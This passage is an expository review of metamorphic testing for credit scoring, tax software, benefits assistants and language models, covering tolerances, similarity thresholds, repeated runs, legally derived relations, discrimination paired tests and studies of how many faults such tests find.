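The source input is an application from someone who earns 2,400 euros a month, and the system predicts a default risk of 8.1%. The provider changes only the income, to 2,900 euros, and the prediction rises to 9.4%. This is a violation, and the 16% relative increase in predicted risk is not trivial. If the lender refuses everyone above 9%, the applicant would be refused because of the higher income.

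A higher predicted risk after an increase in income may not be a fault. The expectation that a person with more money and the same debts will find it easier to repay is a claim about how people behave, and it may not hold everywhere. Suppose households lose a housing benefit of 600 euros a month when their income passes 2,700 euros. Someone on 2,900 euros then has less to spend than someone on 2,400 euros who receives the benefit. If the application form does not ask about benefits, an accurate system should predict a higher risk for the higher income. If the form does ask, changing only the income makes the follow-up input unrealistic, because the applicant still receives a benefit she is no longer entitled to.

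Real data can also appear to contradict the relation. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In the training data, 8.80% of people with a monthly income of up to 2,692 defaulted, compared with 9.12% of those between 2,692 and 4,000. Above that, the rate fell steadily to 4.38% in the highest band. A model that followed these figures closely could produce a violation like the one above.

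However, the figures are weak evidence against the relation. Each band has about 14,000 people, so a gap of 0.32 percentage points is roughly one standard error and could easily be due to chance. People in the two bands also differ in other ways, while the relation compares two applications that differ only in income.

The provider cannot tell from a single violation which explanation is right, but it can repeat the test with other applicants. If the predicted risk rises for nearly every applicant when their income passes about 2,700 euros, the model has probably learned this jump from its training data, and the provider can check whether borrowers with known outcomes show the same jump. If the risk rises for only a few applicants, at scattered incomes, the model has more likely fitted random noise.

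The provider can also make the relation a requirement for its own system, whatever the data show. In *METTLE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) similarly distinguish relations that users expect to hold from those that are necessary properties of the algorithm. A violation of a user expectation may show that a system is unsuitable for its use, even if the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly.

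According to Poretschkin, developers of credit scorecards already commonly require each input to affect the score in only one direction, which is an established best practice but not a regulatory requirement. Such a rule may have little effect on accuracy. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) imposed a comparable rule, that a model must not penalise people for paying earlier, on data from 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. In one set of experiments, the rule changed accuracy only slightly.

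For credit scoring, it is better to base the income relation on a requirement than on the claim about behaviour. To rely on the claim, a provider would have to show that it also holds for refused applicants, whose outcomes are unknown. If the provider adopts the relation as a requirement instead, it only has to justify the requirement and can then count every violation as a failure to meet it.

The exact wording of a relation still matters. One of Poretschkin's scorecards gives the same points to everyone who earns up to 3,000. This satisfies the relation that risk must not rise with income, but would violate a stricter relation under which risk must fall. It also gives six more points to an applicant who leaves the income field blank than to one who enters 2,900. The data support the extra points, since the default rate among people with missing incomes was only 5.48%, but applicants could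 exploit this by withholding their income. The income relation does not cover this case, so the provider would need a separate relation for deleted information.

### Numerical tolerances

Testers usually allow a small discrepancy before they record a violation, since computers round numbers. A larger tolerance can only reduce the number of violations or leave it unchanged. Feng uses a tolerance of 0.05 for every relation. The two examples above have discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.06. In a third example from Feng, the probabilities of "yes" for a question and its opposite add up to 1.05 instead of 1, a discrepancy of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the first two examples are violations. With 0.04 all three are, and with 0.10 none are.

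A tolerance that suits one system may be useless for another. In the credit example, the rise from 8.1% to 9.4% would pass under Feng's tolerance because the discrepancy is only 0.013. The provider should choose a tolerance that fits the decisions its customers make, and could also count every case where the follow-up falls on the other side of the lender's cut-off. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) counts only moderate and large deviations as violations. It recommends that domain experts set the limits, with stricter ones where safety is at stake.

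### Comparing free text

Two free-text answers can mean the same thing without sharing many words, so nearly every relation test on a chatbot would end in a violation if the tester required identical wording. Testers therefore often use a similarity measure, a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and calculates how close the two lists are. A score near 1 means the program rates the texts as nearly equivalent. The tester sets a threshold above which two answers count as the same.

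Suppose a provider tests an assistant that answers questions about social benefits. It paraphrases ten questions, and the ten pairs of answers get these similarity scores:

0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55, 0.31

| Threshold for "same answer" | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 70% |

The assistant and its answers are the same in all three rows, so a violation rate for free text is meaningless unless the provider also reports the measure and threshold.

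Cho and colleagues started with a threshold of 0.6, taken from earlier work. After examining pairs of outputs by hand, they changed it to 0.8 for relations that require the same answer and 0.4 for relations that require a different one. If a pair must score above 0.8 to count as the same and below 0.4 to count as different, both changes make the tests stricter. A pair that scores 0.7 when the answers should match, or 0.5 when they should differ, would have passed before but would now fail.

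Similarity measures also make mistakes that no threshold can remove. The measure Cho and colleagues used sometimes did not count "unknown" and another way of declining to answer as equivalent. A measure might also give a high score to "you can claim after six months" and "you cannot claim after six months", because only one short word differs. Terragni writes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle, so the provider has to test it too, for instance by comparing its results with a caseworker's judgements on a few hundred pairs of answers.

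The provider can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the assistant for a structured answer, such as "entitled", "not entitled" or "unclear", and comparing only those answers. The comparison is then exact, but it no longer covers the explanation that the claimant reads.

### Outputs that vary from run to run

Many language models can give different outputs for the same input, sometimes even at settings meant to remove randomness. A relation test that runs each input only once may therefore fail by chance.

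Suppose the benefits assistant answers "entitled" in 60% of runs and "not entitled" in 40%, both for a question and for its paraphrase. Paraphrasing doesn't change these rates, but if each version is run once, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48).

Statistical metamorphic testing deals with this by running each input many times and using a significance test to judge whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain. According to *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, researchers have applied the method to health care simulations and to an optimisation program that relies on random numbers. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) uses a related statistical test to decide when enough follow-up inputs have passed.

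For example, the assistant might answer "entitled" in 19 of 20 runs for the original question and in 12 of 20 for the paraphrase. If the paraphrase made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. A tester who uses the conventional limit of 5% would record a violation. If each question were run only five times, and the assistant answered "entitled" five times for the original and three times for the paraphrase, the tester would not record a violation, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 44% of the time.

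With a 5% limit, if a provider carries out 1,000 relation tests and the system satisfies every relation, up to about 50 tests will still show a violation by chance. The provider can set a stricter limit, but then needs more runs to detect the same gap. With two inputs per test and 20 runs per input, 1,000 tests already require 40,000 runs.

The statistical comparison can also hide serious inconsistency. The assistant with the 60/40 split passes it, even though it may give the same claimant opposite answers on different days. The provider should therefore report how often the system contradicts itself on the same input, alongside the results for the relation.

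Cho and colleagues provide data on how much repeated runs matter. They carried out 561,267 relation tests on three language models, of which 99,099 failed, and ran the failed ones nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, while 62% failed in at least six. Their figures imply very different violation rates, depending on the rule:

| A relation test counts as a violation if it fails in | Violation rate |
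|---|---|
| the first run | 18% |
| at least 6 of 10 runs | at least 11% |
| all 10 runs | 5% |

The middle figure is a minimum because the tests that passed at first were not repeated, and some might have failed most of the time if rerun.

Some systems vary very little. Feng sent the same requests three times to 22 self-hosted models, and each model gave identical answers every time. Two of five models hosted by other companies varied, by 0.002 and 0.010 on average. The 0.010 variation is small compared with Feng's tolerance of 0.05, but it is nearly as large as the 0.013 rise in the credit example. A provider should measure this variation before choosing a tolerance.

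Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies of metamorphic testing and language models and found that many rely on one or a few runs. They call for repeated runs, significance tests, and records of the model version and settings, since the company hosting a model may change it without notice. They also describe AgentAssay, a tool for testing AI agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". This option is sensible for assessors too, because finding no significant difference in five runs is poor evidence that the system satisfies the relation.

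### How testers find relations

Experts have traditionally found relations by hand, using their knowledge of the subject and of common programming mistakes. Chen, Cheung and Yiu derived the relations for shortest-route programs from a typical error in how those programs update distances.

Some relations expose far more faults than others. Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe an experiment with faulty versions of a shortest-route program. The simplest relation, that the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, worked best. They explain that reversing the route makes the program search in a very different order, so a fault is less likely to affect both runs in the same way. Renumbering the points on the map left the search largely unchanged and exposed fewer faults.

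Published collections save some of this work, but a relation valid for one system may not be valid for another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a system that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "the movie is good" to "the movie is excellent" should not change the label. But if a system scores how positive a review is, the same change should probably raise the score. Cho and colleagues make the same point about replacing "great" with "superb".

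Testers now also use language models to propose relations from manuals, requirements, program code or existing tests, and researchers have tried this with legal texts. Zheng and colleagues summarise the results. In an early study of nine systems, ChatGPT proposed some correct relations, but many others were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found relations that human testers had overlooked but also proposed plausible, incorrect ones. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, a method that combined the model's self-checks with expert feedback found all 44 relations that the experts had identified and 24 more.

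GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But relations still need to be justified, even with a better model. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "validity bottleneck", in which checking relations may replace finding them as the main difficulty. Checking matters because a relation that is too strict causes false alarms, while one that is too weak misses faults.

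### Checking that a relation is valid

Zheng and colleagues suggest four approaches: experts can review the relations, testers can compare them with specifications and known constraints, several language models can criticise one another's proposals, and testers can rank relations by their confidence in each. Agreement between models is probably the weakest evidence, because models trained on similar text may repeat the same false claim, such as that a higher income always means a lower risk.

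Even a valid relation gives false alarms if the follow-up inputs do not meet its input relation. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes an automated check in which a second language model judges whether the original and follow-up texts imply each other. Both directions are necessary because a follow-up text can lose information without contradicting the original. For example, "a single parent with two children" implies "a parent with two children", but not the reverse, and the difference might affect a claim for benefits. The method also measures how unnatural the follow-up text is compared with the original. The check is approximate because the second model can be wrong.

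Making such checks stricter leaves fewer usable tests. *SANE* (2026) presents a tool that generates relation tests for language models that grade other systems' outputs. The tool groups the tests into families and samples ten cases from each. When a family needed at least six of the ten cases to count as validated, the tool produced 77 validated families, 31 of which detected faults. When a family needed all ten, 22 remained, 8 of which detected faults. The comparison tool went from 10 fault-detecting families to 7, so SANE's large advantage almost disappeared.

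The timing of these decisions also matters. Feng fixed the list of relations before examining any model's outputs and excluded candidates that appeared to follow from others on the list. A provider that removes a relation after seeing its system fail may have a good reason, such as the housing benefit in the income example, but it should record the original relation, the violations and the reason for removing it. Without that record, an assessor cannot tell whether the provider corrected a mistake in the test or discarded evidence of a real failure.

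## Can the relations be taken from the law itself?

In the credit-scoring example, the income relation is safer as a requirement than as a claim about how people behave, but somebody still has to justify the requirement. A statute can justify it if the statute specifies how results must differ between people. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on programs that prepare US income tax returns.

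Tax preparation programs are mostly conventional software, not AI, but testers still face the oracle problem. According to *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, working out one person's correct tax takes accounting and legal expertise, and privacy concerns make it hard to obtain real returns. Taxpayers bear the cost of errors. In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the US Tax Court held that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against a penalty for an inaccurate return.

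### The argument from precedent

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi (2024), in *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software*, make the fullest argument for using relations here. US law follows *stare decisis*, the doctrine of precedent, which requires similar cases to receive similar rulings. They infer that a tester should judge a tax program by comparing taxpayers in similar situations.

The conclusion is reasonable, but precedent does little to support it. Precedent binds courts to earlier rulings on points of law. A blind taxpayer gets a larger deduction because Congress put it in the tax code, not because a court once ruled for another blind taxpayer. A better basis is that a statute applies the same rules to everybody, so two people with the same relevant facts must get the same result. If their results differ, the difference must come from a fact that the statute makes relevant.

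This version also works in Europe. Most EU countries have no doctrine of binding precedent like the American one, but their statutes are general too, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees equality before the law. Neither principle specifies which taxpayers are alike, so the tester has to look for that in the detailed rules.

### Relations from the US tax return

The 2022 tax study presents 16 relations for the tax year 2020, written from official forms and guidance with the help of legal and tax experts. They cover five areas: age and disability, the earned income credit for low-paid workers, the child tax credit, education credits, and itemised deductions (expenses that a taxpayer lists instead of taking a standard deduction).

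In the formulas below, f(x) is the refund the program calculates for taxpayer x, and is negative if x owes money. The symbol ≡ means two taxpayers are identical except in the field named in brackets.

One relation says that a joint filer with a disabled spouse must receive at least the benefit of a similar filer without one:

x files jointly, x ≡ [spouse's sight] y, x's spouse is blind, y's spouse is not ⇒ f(x) ≥ f(y)

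The formula covers fewer cases than the wording. It includes only blindness and, in a second clause, spouses aged 65 or over, because these are the conditions that raise the standard deduction.

Another relation says that a couple with an income above $56,844 cannot benefit from the earned income credit, so claiming it must not change their refund:

x files jointly, income of x > 56,844, x ≡ [credit claimed] y, credit of x > 0, credit of y = 0 ⇒ f(x) = f(y)

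In 2020 this limit applied only to couples with three or more children. Other couples had lower limits, so a program that wrongly paid the credit to a childless couple with an income of $50,000 would still satisfy the relation.

Two of the 16 relations compare four taxpayers. The education credit shrinks as a couple's income rises from $160,000 to $180,000, so a larger claim must be worth at least as much to a couple below that range as to a couple within it:

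f(x) − f(y) ≥ f(x′) − f(y′)

Here x and y have the same income, of at most $160,000, and x′ and y′ have the same income within the range. Both x and x′ claim the larger credit, and y and y′ claim the smaller one.

Writing such formulas by hand is slow. In *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to translate 33 tax rules from English into logic. Even with the better prompts, it made one or two mistakes per rule on average. Its most common mistake was leaving out the condition that the two taxpayers must otherwise be identical. It also copied "≥" from an example when the rule required the opposite. A reviewer should look for both mistakes.

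### Faults in OpenTaxSolver

The researchers tested the 2018 to 2021 versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. Their tool, TenForty, randomly changes a starting taxpayer's fields to make a source input, then changes the source input to make a follow-up input that fits the relation. It runs the program on both and records a violation if the outputs break the relation by more than a dollar. The search then concentrates on taxpayers similar to those with the largest violation so far.

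If a source input produces no violations, the tool tries at least 90 follow-ups before moving on, enough to detect a violation rate of 5% about 99% of the time.

The tool tested each relation for 15 minutes and repeated this ten times. It found no violations in the 2018 and 2019 versions, but the 2020 version violated seven relations and the 2021 version violated six. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

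| Relation | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| No earned income credit for couples above the income limit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| No earned income credit for married people who file separately (2020 rule) | 16,381 of 19,936 | Rule changed; no violations of the new relation |
| No education credit for married people who file separately | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
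| No education credit for couples with $180,000 or more | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| Medical expenses up to 7.5% of income have no effect | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| A larger education credit does not reduce the refund | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| Itemising deductions above the standard amount does not reduce the refund | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

To explain the violations, the researchers trained decision trees to separate failed tests from passed ones. For married people who filed separately in 2020, the tree showed that the program broke the earned income relation except when income was below $16,720 and the refund below about $80. A second tree, trained on records of how the code ran, pointed to a loop at line 93 and a condition at line 2,156. A developer can use the first tree to see which taxpayers are affected and the second to decide where in the code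 to look.

For medical expenses, violations occurred when the user itemised deductions and entered more than $13,487. The researchers suspect that the 2020 update, which let users choose whether to itemise, did not handle every case. They attribute the rare violations in the last two rows to numerical approximation when the refund is close to zero.

The first four relations in the table change only the amount of credit on the form. When the program violates one of them, it has accepted the amount without properly checking eligibility. That is a serious fault in a program people rely on for advice, though a developer might reply that the user is responsible for checking eligibility. The statute defines who is eligible for the credit, but not which checks the software must make.

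In 2021 the law began to allow married people who file separately to claim the earned income credit, so one of the program's faults became correct behaviour without a change to its code.

### Comparing several incomes

A relation between two taxpayers can miss a basic error. Suppose the tax rate is 10% up to $11,600 and 12% above that. Someone with a taxable income of $20,000 owes $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on the whole amount gives $2,400, but it still satisfies the relation that a higher income must not reduce the tax.

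Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, use this example to argue for relations that compare rates of change across several taxpayers. One of their tests uses three incomes around $40,525, where the rate for a single filer rises from 12% to 22%. If t is the tax:

R₁ = (t(40,525) − t(35,000)) ÷ 5,525 = 12%

R₂ = (t(48,000) − t(35,000)) ÷ 13,000 ≈ 17.8%

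The relation requires R₂ > R₁. A flat tax of 12% fails because both rates are 12%. However, a program that wrongly charged 20% in the upper band would pass, because the relation checks only that the rate rises.

The paper also gives a general formula, which looks more rigorous than the sentence it came from but tests something else. The formula is meant to reject flat taxes, but a flat tax passes because the formula requires two rates of change to differ by less than 12 percentage points, and under a flat tax they are equal.

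The researchers built these tests into Synedrion, a group of language-model agents that writes tax software. One agent turns official guidance into structured rules, others write and review the code, and another generates relation tests and sends violations back for repair. To measure the results, the researchers wrote their own reference program for the tax year 2021. The table shows the share of test cases passed by the worst of ten generated programs on the hardest of the six tasks, the taxation of retirement payments.

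| Model | One model, prompted to reason in steps | Agents without relation tests | Agents with two-taxpayer relations | Agents with relations among several taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 78% | 86% | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the work among agents, but relation tests added another 15 to 24 percentage points. The researchers compared the programs with a reference, so this gain is in correct answers and not just in consistency. The full set of tests also raised the number of tokens the models processed on this task from about 111,000 to 450,000. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues did not try putting the same effort into other kinds of review, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts at repair. All three models are well behind current ones, which would probably start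 from a higher level and have less to gain.

### Paired tests for discrimination

Discrimination law supplies a relation for systems such as credit scoring, where no statute fixes the correct output. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

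A paired test looks for direct discrimination by changing only the protected characteristic:

- Rᵢ: x₂ is the same application as x₁, except for the applicant's sex.
- Rₒ: f(x₂) = f(x₁).

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues give a similar example for tax audits, in which changing a taxpayer's race should not change the outcome. The altered application parallels the EU definition of direct discrimination, which includes a comparison with how another person would have been treated. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, a violation shows that the changed characteristic affected the result.

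However, the law does not always require equal outputs. The relation for a blind spouse allows a larger refund, and an employer may have to make adjustments for a disabled worker. The tester has to find out whether the law requires equal treatment, permits a difference or requires one.

The first objection to paired tests concerns proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about the protected characteristic. Suppose a credit-scoring system never receives the applicant's sex but refuses 30% of part-time workers and 10% of full-time workers. If 40% of women and 10% of men who apply work part-time, the refusal rates are:

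women: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

men: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

Women are refused 50% more often than men, yet the violation rate in the paired test is zero. The US tax code provides a real example. It takes no account of race, but Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite research by Beverly Moran that found Black and white people with similar incomes paid different amounts of tax, because their circumstances differed in other ways that affect tax.

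The best reply is that a paired test is evidence about direct discrimination, and that the provider must separately compare men's and women's refusal rates to test for indirect discrimination. That comparison needs data on applicants' sex but no repayment labels. Labels matter if the provider wants to justify a difference in those rates by showing that part-time workers default more often.

Paired tests can also produce unrealistic people. If a tester changes the sex of an applicant who has taken maternity leave, the file may describe a man who has taken maternity leave. If the output then changes, the system might be reacting to an odd application. An unchanged output is also hard to interpret, because the system may have ignored the edit.

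*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) shows that language models can do something similar. The researchers added a contradictory fact to tax cases, such as a joint filing by a couple already described as filing separately. The four most accurate models still gave the answer to the original case 63–76% of the time, without signalling a problem. When asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

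A provider could use such a check to discard contradictory pairs, or could change related details together. But discarding every applicant who has taken maternity leave would remove a group that is especially exposed to discrimination. The provider could instead compare real applicants who are alike in most other respects. These pairs are realistic, but they usually differ in more than one way, so a difference in output is weaker evidence.

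The most serious objection is that some characteristics cannot be changed alone. Ethnic origin can affect where people live, which schools they attend and what jobs employers offer them. A test that changes only the recorded ethnicity ignores these effects, but one that also changes address, education and income no longer compares people in the same financial position.

One response is to draw a causal graph, a diagram of which facts influence which others, and use it to decide what else should change. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues propose this for tax tests, but note that few suitable causal models exist. A graph makes the tester's assumptions visible, but it can't be used to determine which influences the law should treat as discrimination. A narrower reply is more convincing. Changing only the recorded ethnicity, or the name at the top of a CV, still shows whether the system reacts to that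 information, which is useful to know even if it is not the whole effect of ethnicity.

### How much authority the statute provides

When a valid relation follows from a statute, a violation means that at least one output is legally wrong, so the provider cannot dismiss the relation as a matter of opinion, as it could an engineer's. But the tester may make a mistake when translating the statute into a relation, and the relation then lacks the statute's authority.

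*AutoMT* (2025) turns traffic rules into tests for self-driving cars. The rule in its instructions to the language model requires drivers to stop at a steady red light, but the resulting relation requires only that the car slow down when the tester adds a red light. A car that slowed down and then drove through the light would pass.

A relation can also be too strict. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues write a formula in which a blind taxpayer must owe less than an otherwise identical sighted one. If both earn too little to owe tax, both owe nothing, so a correct program violates the relation. Replacing "less than" with "no more than" removes this false alarm, but a program that ignored blindness would then pass. The tester needs the strict version for people whose tax is reduced by the blindness deduction, and the weaker version for everyone else.

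Credits that phase in or out cause similar problems. The earned income credit first rises with earnings and only later falls, so the plausible rule that a poorer worker should receive at least as much credit as a richer one does not always hold. The child tax credit for couples falls by $50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, of income above $400,000. A couple whose income rises from $401,000 to $401,001 therefore loses $50 of credit, and a relation requiring tax to rise smoothly with income would wrongly report a fault.

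Even the test with three incomes can fail a correct program, because it assumes that the incomes are taxable incomes. If they are incomes before the standard deduction, which was $12,550 for a single filer in 2021, all three fall within the 12% band after the deduction. R₁ and R₂ are then equal, which the test counts as an error.

Relations can also stop holding when the law changes. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) applied the previous year's law to 2,000 synthetic US tax returns and found that the tax changed by at least 1% on half of them. A tester who checked the 2021 program against the 2020 relation for married people filing separately would have reported correct behaviour as a fault.

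More seriously, lawyers may disagree about what the statute means. Bae studied a Korean rule that let some firms keep their status as small or medium-sized enterprises until March 2018. The text leaves open whether these firms then qualified for three more years, and no court or ministry has decided. Bae wrote an automatic check based on the reading that they did not. A language model wrote a program that failed the check, and the model then repaired the program.

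Where the repair changed a decision, the firms' annual reports agreed with the repaired program in 215 cases and with the original in 170. Before Bae corrected errors in the data from those reports, they had agreed more often with the original program, by 212 cases to 192. The check had enforced one reading of the law on an open question, and the evidence about which reading firms followed depended on careful data cleaning. A relation based on the same reading would have the same weakness.

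Official instructions can reduce this difficulty. *Law And Order* (2026) generates tax programs from the instructions for tax forms because these need much less legal interpretation than statutes. However, the relation then depends on the tax authority's reading of the law. Relying on a language model to find the relation is riskier. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, points out that a relation inferred by a model becomes a specification that nobody supplied. Such a relation has the statute's authority only after someone has checked it against the text.

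The law supplies many relations for a benefits assistant, because statutes and regulations determine who is entitled to what, but far fewer for credit scoring. Discrimination law restricts how a lender may treat applicants, but no statute specifies how much an extra 500 euros of income should reduce the predicted risk of default.

Where the law does fix the outcome, a provider can often also calculate some correct answers. Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic did this in 2020 for "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania website that predicts eligibility for benefits. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report that the pair wrote their own program from the official rules, then ran it and the website on households drawn from census data. The website predicted that every household was ineligible for subsidised childcare, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. Testing the relation that a lower income must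 not make an eligible household ineligible would have missed this fault, because the website gave every household the same answer.

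## How many real faults do relation tests find, and how many do they miss?

The Pennsylvania benefits website shows that a relation test can miss a very large fault. It is hard to measure how often this happens because testers mostly use relations on systems whose faults nobody knows. Researchers either plant faults in a working program and count how many the relations expose, or run relation tests on labeled inputs and compare the results.

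The word "fault" means different things in these experiments. A planted fault is one change to a program's code, whereas a violation is one failed relation test. A single cause can produce thousands of violations, so counting violations does not give the number of faults. Terragni points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads a developer to a place in the code, while the cause of a language model's violation may lie somewhere in billions of learned parameters.

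### Planted faults

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues planted coding errors in two image classifiers for *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018). One used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to recognise handwritten digits. The other used a deep neural network to sort colour photographs into ten classes. The researchers wrote four relations for each classifier and caught 71% of the errors.

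Most of the relations for the digit classifier compare two rounds of training. For example, the tester reorders the pixels in the same way in every training and test image, trains the classifier again, and expects every score to stay the same to within 0.000001. Another relation works on a classifier that has already finished training. A linear classifier gives an image x the score

D(x) = w · x + b

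where x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If the tester doubles and then triples every pixel value, the score must change by equal steps:

D(2x) − D(x) = w · x = D(3x) − D(2x)

The researchers proved such relations from the mathematics of the classifier, so a violation is good evidence of a coding error. But this relation holds for any weights, so a classifier with random weights would satisfy it and still misread most digits.

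The 71% therefore applies to mistakes in code. Dwarakanath and colleagues wanted to rule these out first because developers usually respond to a wrong output by collecting more data, which does not help if the code is at fault. If a credit-scoring system has learned from a bad year for small businesses, its code may be correct, and these relations would not detect the problem. An assessor who can only query the finished system could not run most of them, since they require retraining. Later researchers have paid more attention to how trained models behave.

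Results are better for ordinary software. In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) planted 3,229 faults, one at a time, in seven programs, including ones that calculate phone bills and baggage fees. They derived between 142 and 25,168 relations for each program from its specification. With the most demanding method of choosing source inputs, their tests caught nearly all the planted faults in four of the seven programs.

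The relation tests also found a fault that nobody had planted. One of the programs, which splits text into words and symbols, did not check whether a quotation had a closing mark. Researchers had used this program in testing experiments for more than a decade without noticing the fault.

These programs have specifications from which a tester can derive thousands of exact relations, and the planted faults were small edits to the code. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no such specification, and its faults are not small code edits, so its provider should not expect relation tests to find nearly all of them.

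### Language models compared with labels

Zheng and colleagues counted 70 studies up to April 2026 that apply metamorphic testing to language models. Cho and colleagues ran one of the largest, using labelled data so that they could compare metamorphic testing with checking outputs against the labels. They implemented 36 of their 191 relations and tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2.

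The models had four tasks:

- answer a question about a passage;
- decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- rate how positive or negative a sentence is;
- name the relationship between two people or things in a text.

For each task, the researchers used 1,000 labelled examples from a well-known dataset as source inputs. Of the roughly 561,000 relation tests, 18% ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. The rate varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

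The researchers then compared each source output with its label:

| | Source output right | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

Rounding takes the sum to 101%.

In 53% of the tests, neither method found anything wrong. In another 27%, the model gave a wrong answer but still satisfied the relation, so the relation test missed the fault. The model violated the relation in only about 10 of every 37 tests with a wrong source output. Cho and colleagues explain that a wrong source output often leads to a similarly wrong follow-up output.

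In the 11% of cases, the source output was right but the relation failed. Unless the violation is a false alarm, the follow-up output must be wrong. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that a sentence about a man playing did not show that he was performing, since he might have been playing at home. When the researchers paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that the sentence did show this. In the remaining 10%, both methods reported a problem.

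Cho and colleagues present the 11% as failures that testing with labels overlooks. This is only partly right, because they checked only the source outputs against labels. If a relation requires the answer to stay the same, the label for the source input is also correct for the follow-up. A provider with labels could therefore check both outputs and find many of the same errors.

The two figures in the bottom row add up to 21%, more than the overall violation rate of 18%. Averaging probably explains part of the difference. The four figures match the mean of the study's separate averages for relations, tasks and models, and such averages give extra weight to the tasks with the fewest tests.

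The results for individual tasks are more informative than the overall average:

| Task | Violation rate | Holds, output right | Holds, output wrong | Fails, output right | Fails, output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17% | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 25% | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
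| Relationship between two things | 32% | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |

In the last task, the models' answers differed from the label 87% of the time, but they were probably wrong less often than that. Each label gives only one answer, even when more than one is correct. For example, a model can correctly describe Charles II as either the son or the successor of Charles I. Comparing answers with labels therefore also produces false alarms, and this task raises the average share of wrong outputs in the four-cell table. In the other three tasks, 18% to 29% of source outputs were wrong, and most of those wrong outputs still satisfied the relation.

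### Real faults and false alarms

Cho and colleagues also reviewed a sample of violations by hand. They report 937 violations in their introduction, of which about 60% were real faults, but 967 and 62% in their results section. They say an earlier project that tested language models with relations did not check for false alarms.

The 62% describes the reviewed sample and may not hold for all the violations. The sample took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that failed 20 times counted as much as one that failed 5,000 times. The three authors did the reviewing and divided the sample among themselves, so there is no way to tell how often two reviewers would have agreed.

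The proportion of false alarms also varies widely around the average. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in the study, reports that false alarms made up between 0% and 70% of the violations, depending on the relation and task. Cho and colleagues compared their study with fifteen earlier studies of language software, which had found between 0% and 57%.

Faulty follow-up inputs caused the most false alarms. In one case, the software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and a reader could reasonably fail to understand the question. Sometimes a change that should have altered the answer was too slight to do so.

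Most of the other false alarms came from comparing outputs. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity measure handled "unknown" answers poorly. In the relationship task, 24% occurred because two different answers were both correct. The task with three fixed answers had no false alarms of this kind, which supports the earlier suggestion that a benefits assistant should return a structured answer.

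Repeating the tests does not reliably remove false alarms. Of the violations that reviewers judged to be real, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty follow-up inputs. This makes sense because a garbled question stays garbled when the test is repeated. A provider that counts only violations that recur every time would therefore discard many real faults and keep a larger share of these false alarms. Repetition works better against false alarms caused by mistakes in comparing outputs, of which at most 11% recurred in all ten runs.

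More recent work counts false alarms in a more useful way. *LGMT* (2026), a method that tests language models' reasoning with relations from formal logic, has a reviewer inspect a random sample of violations and calculate:

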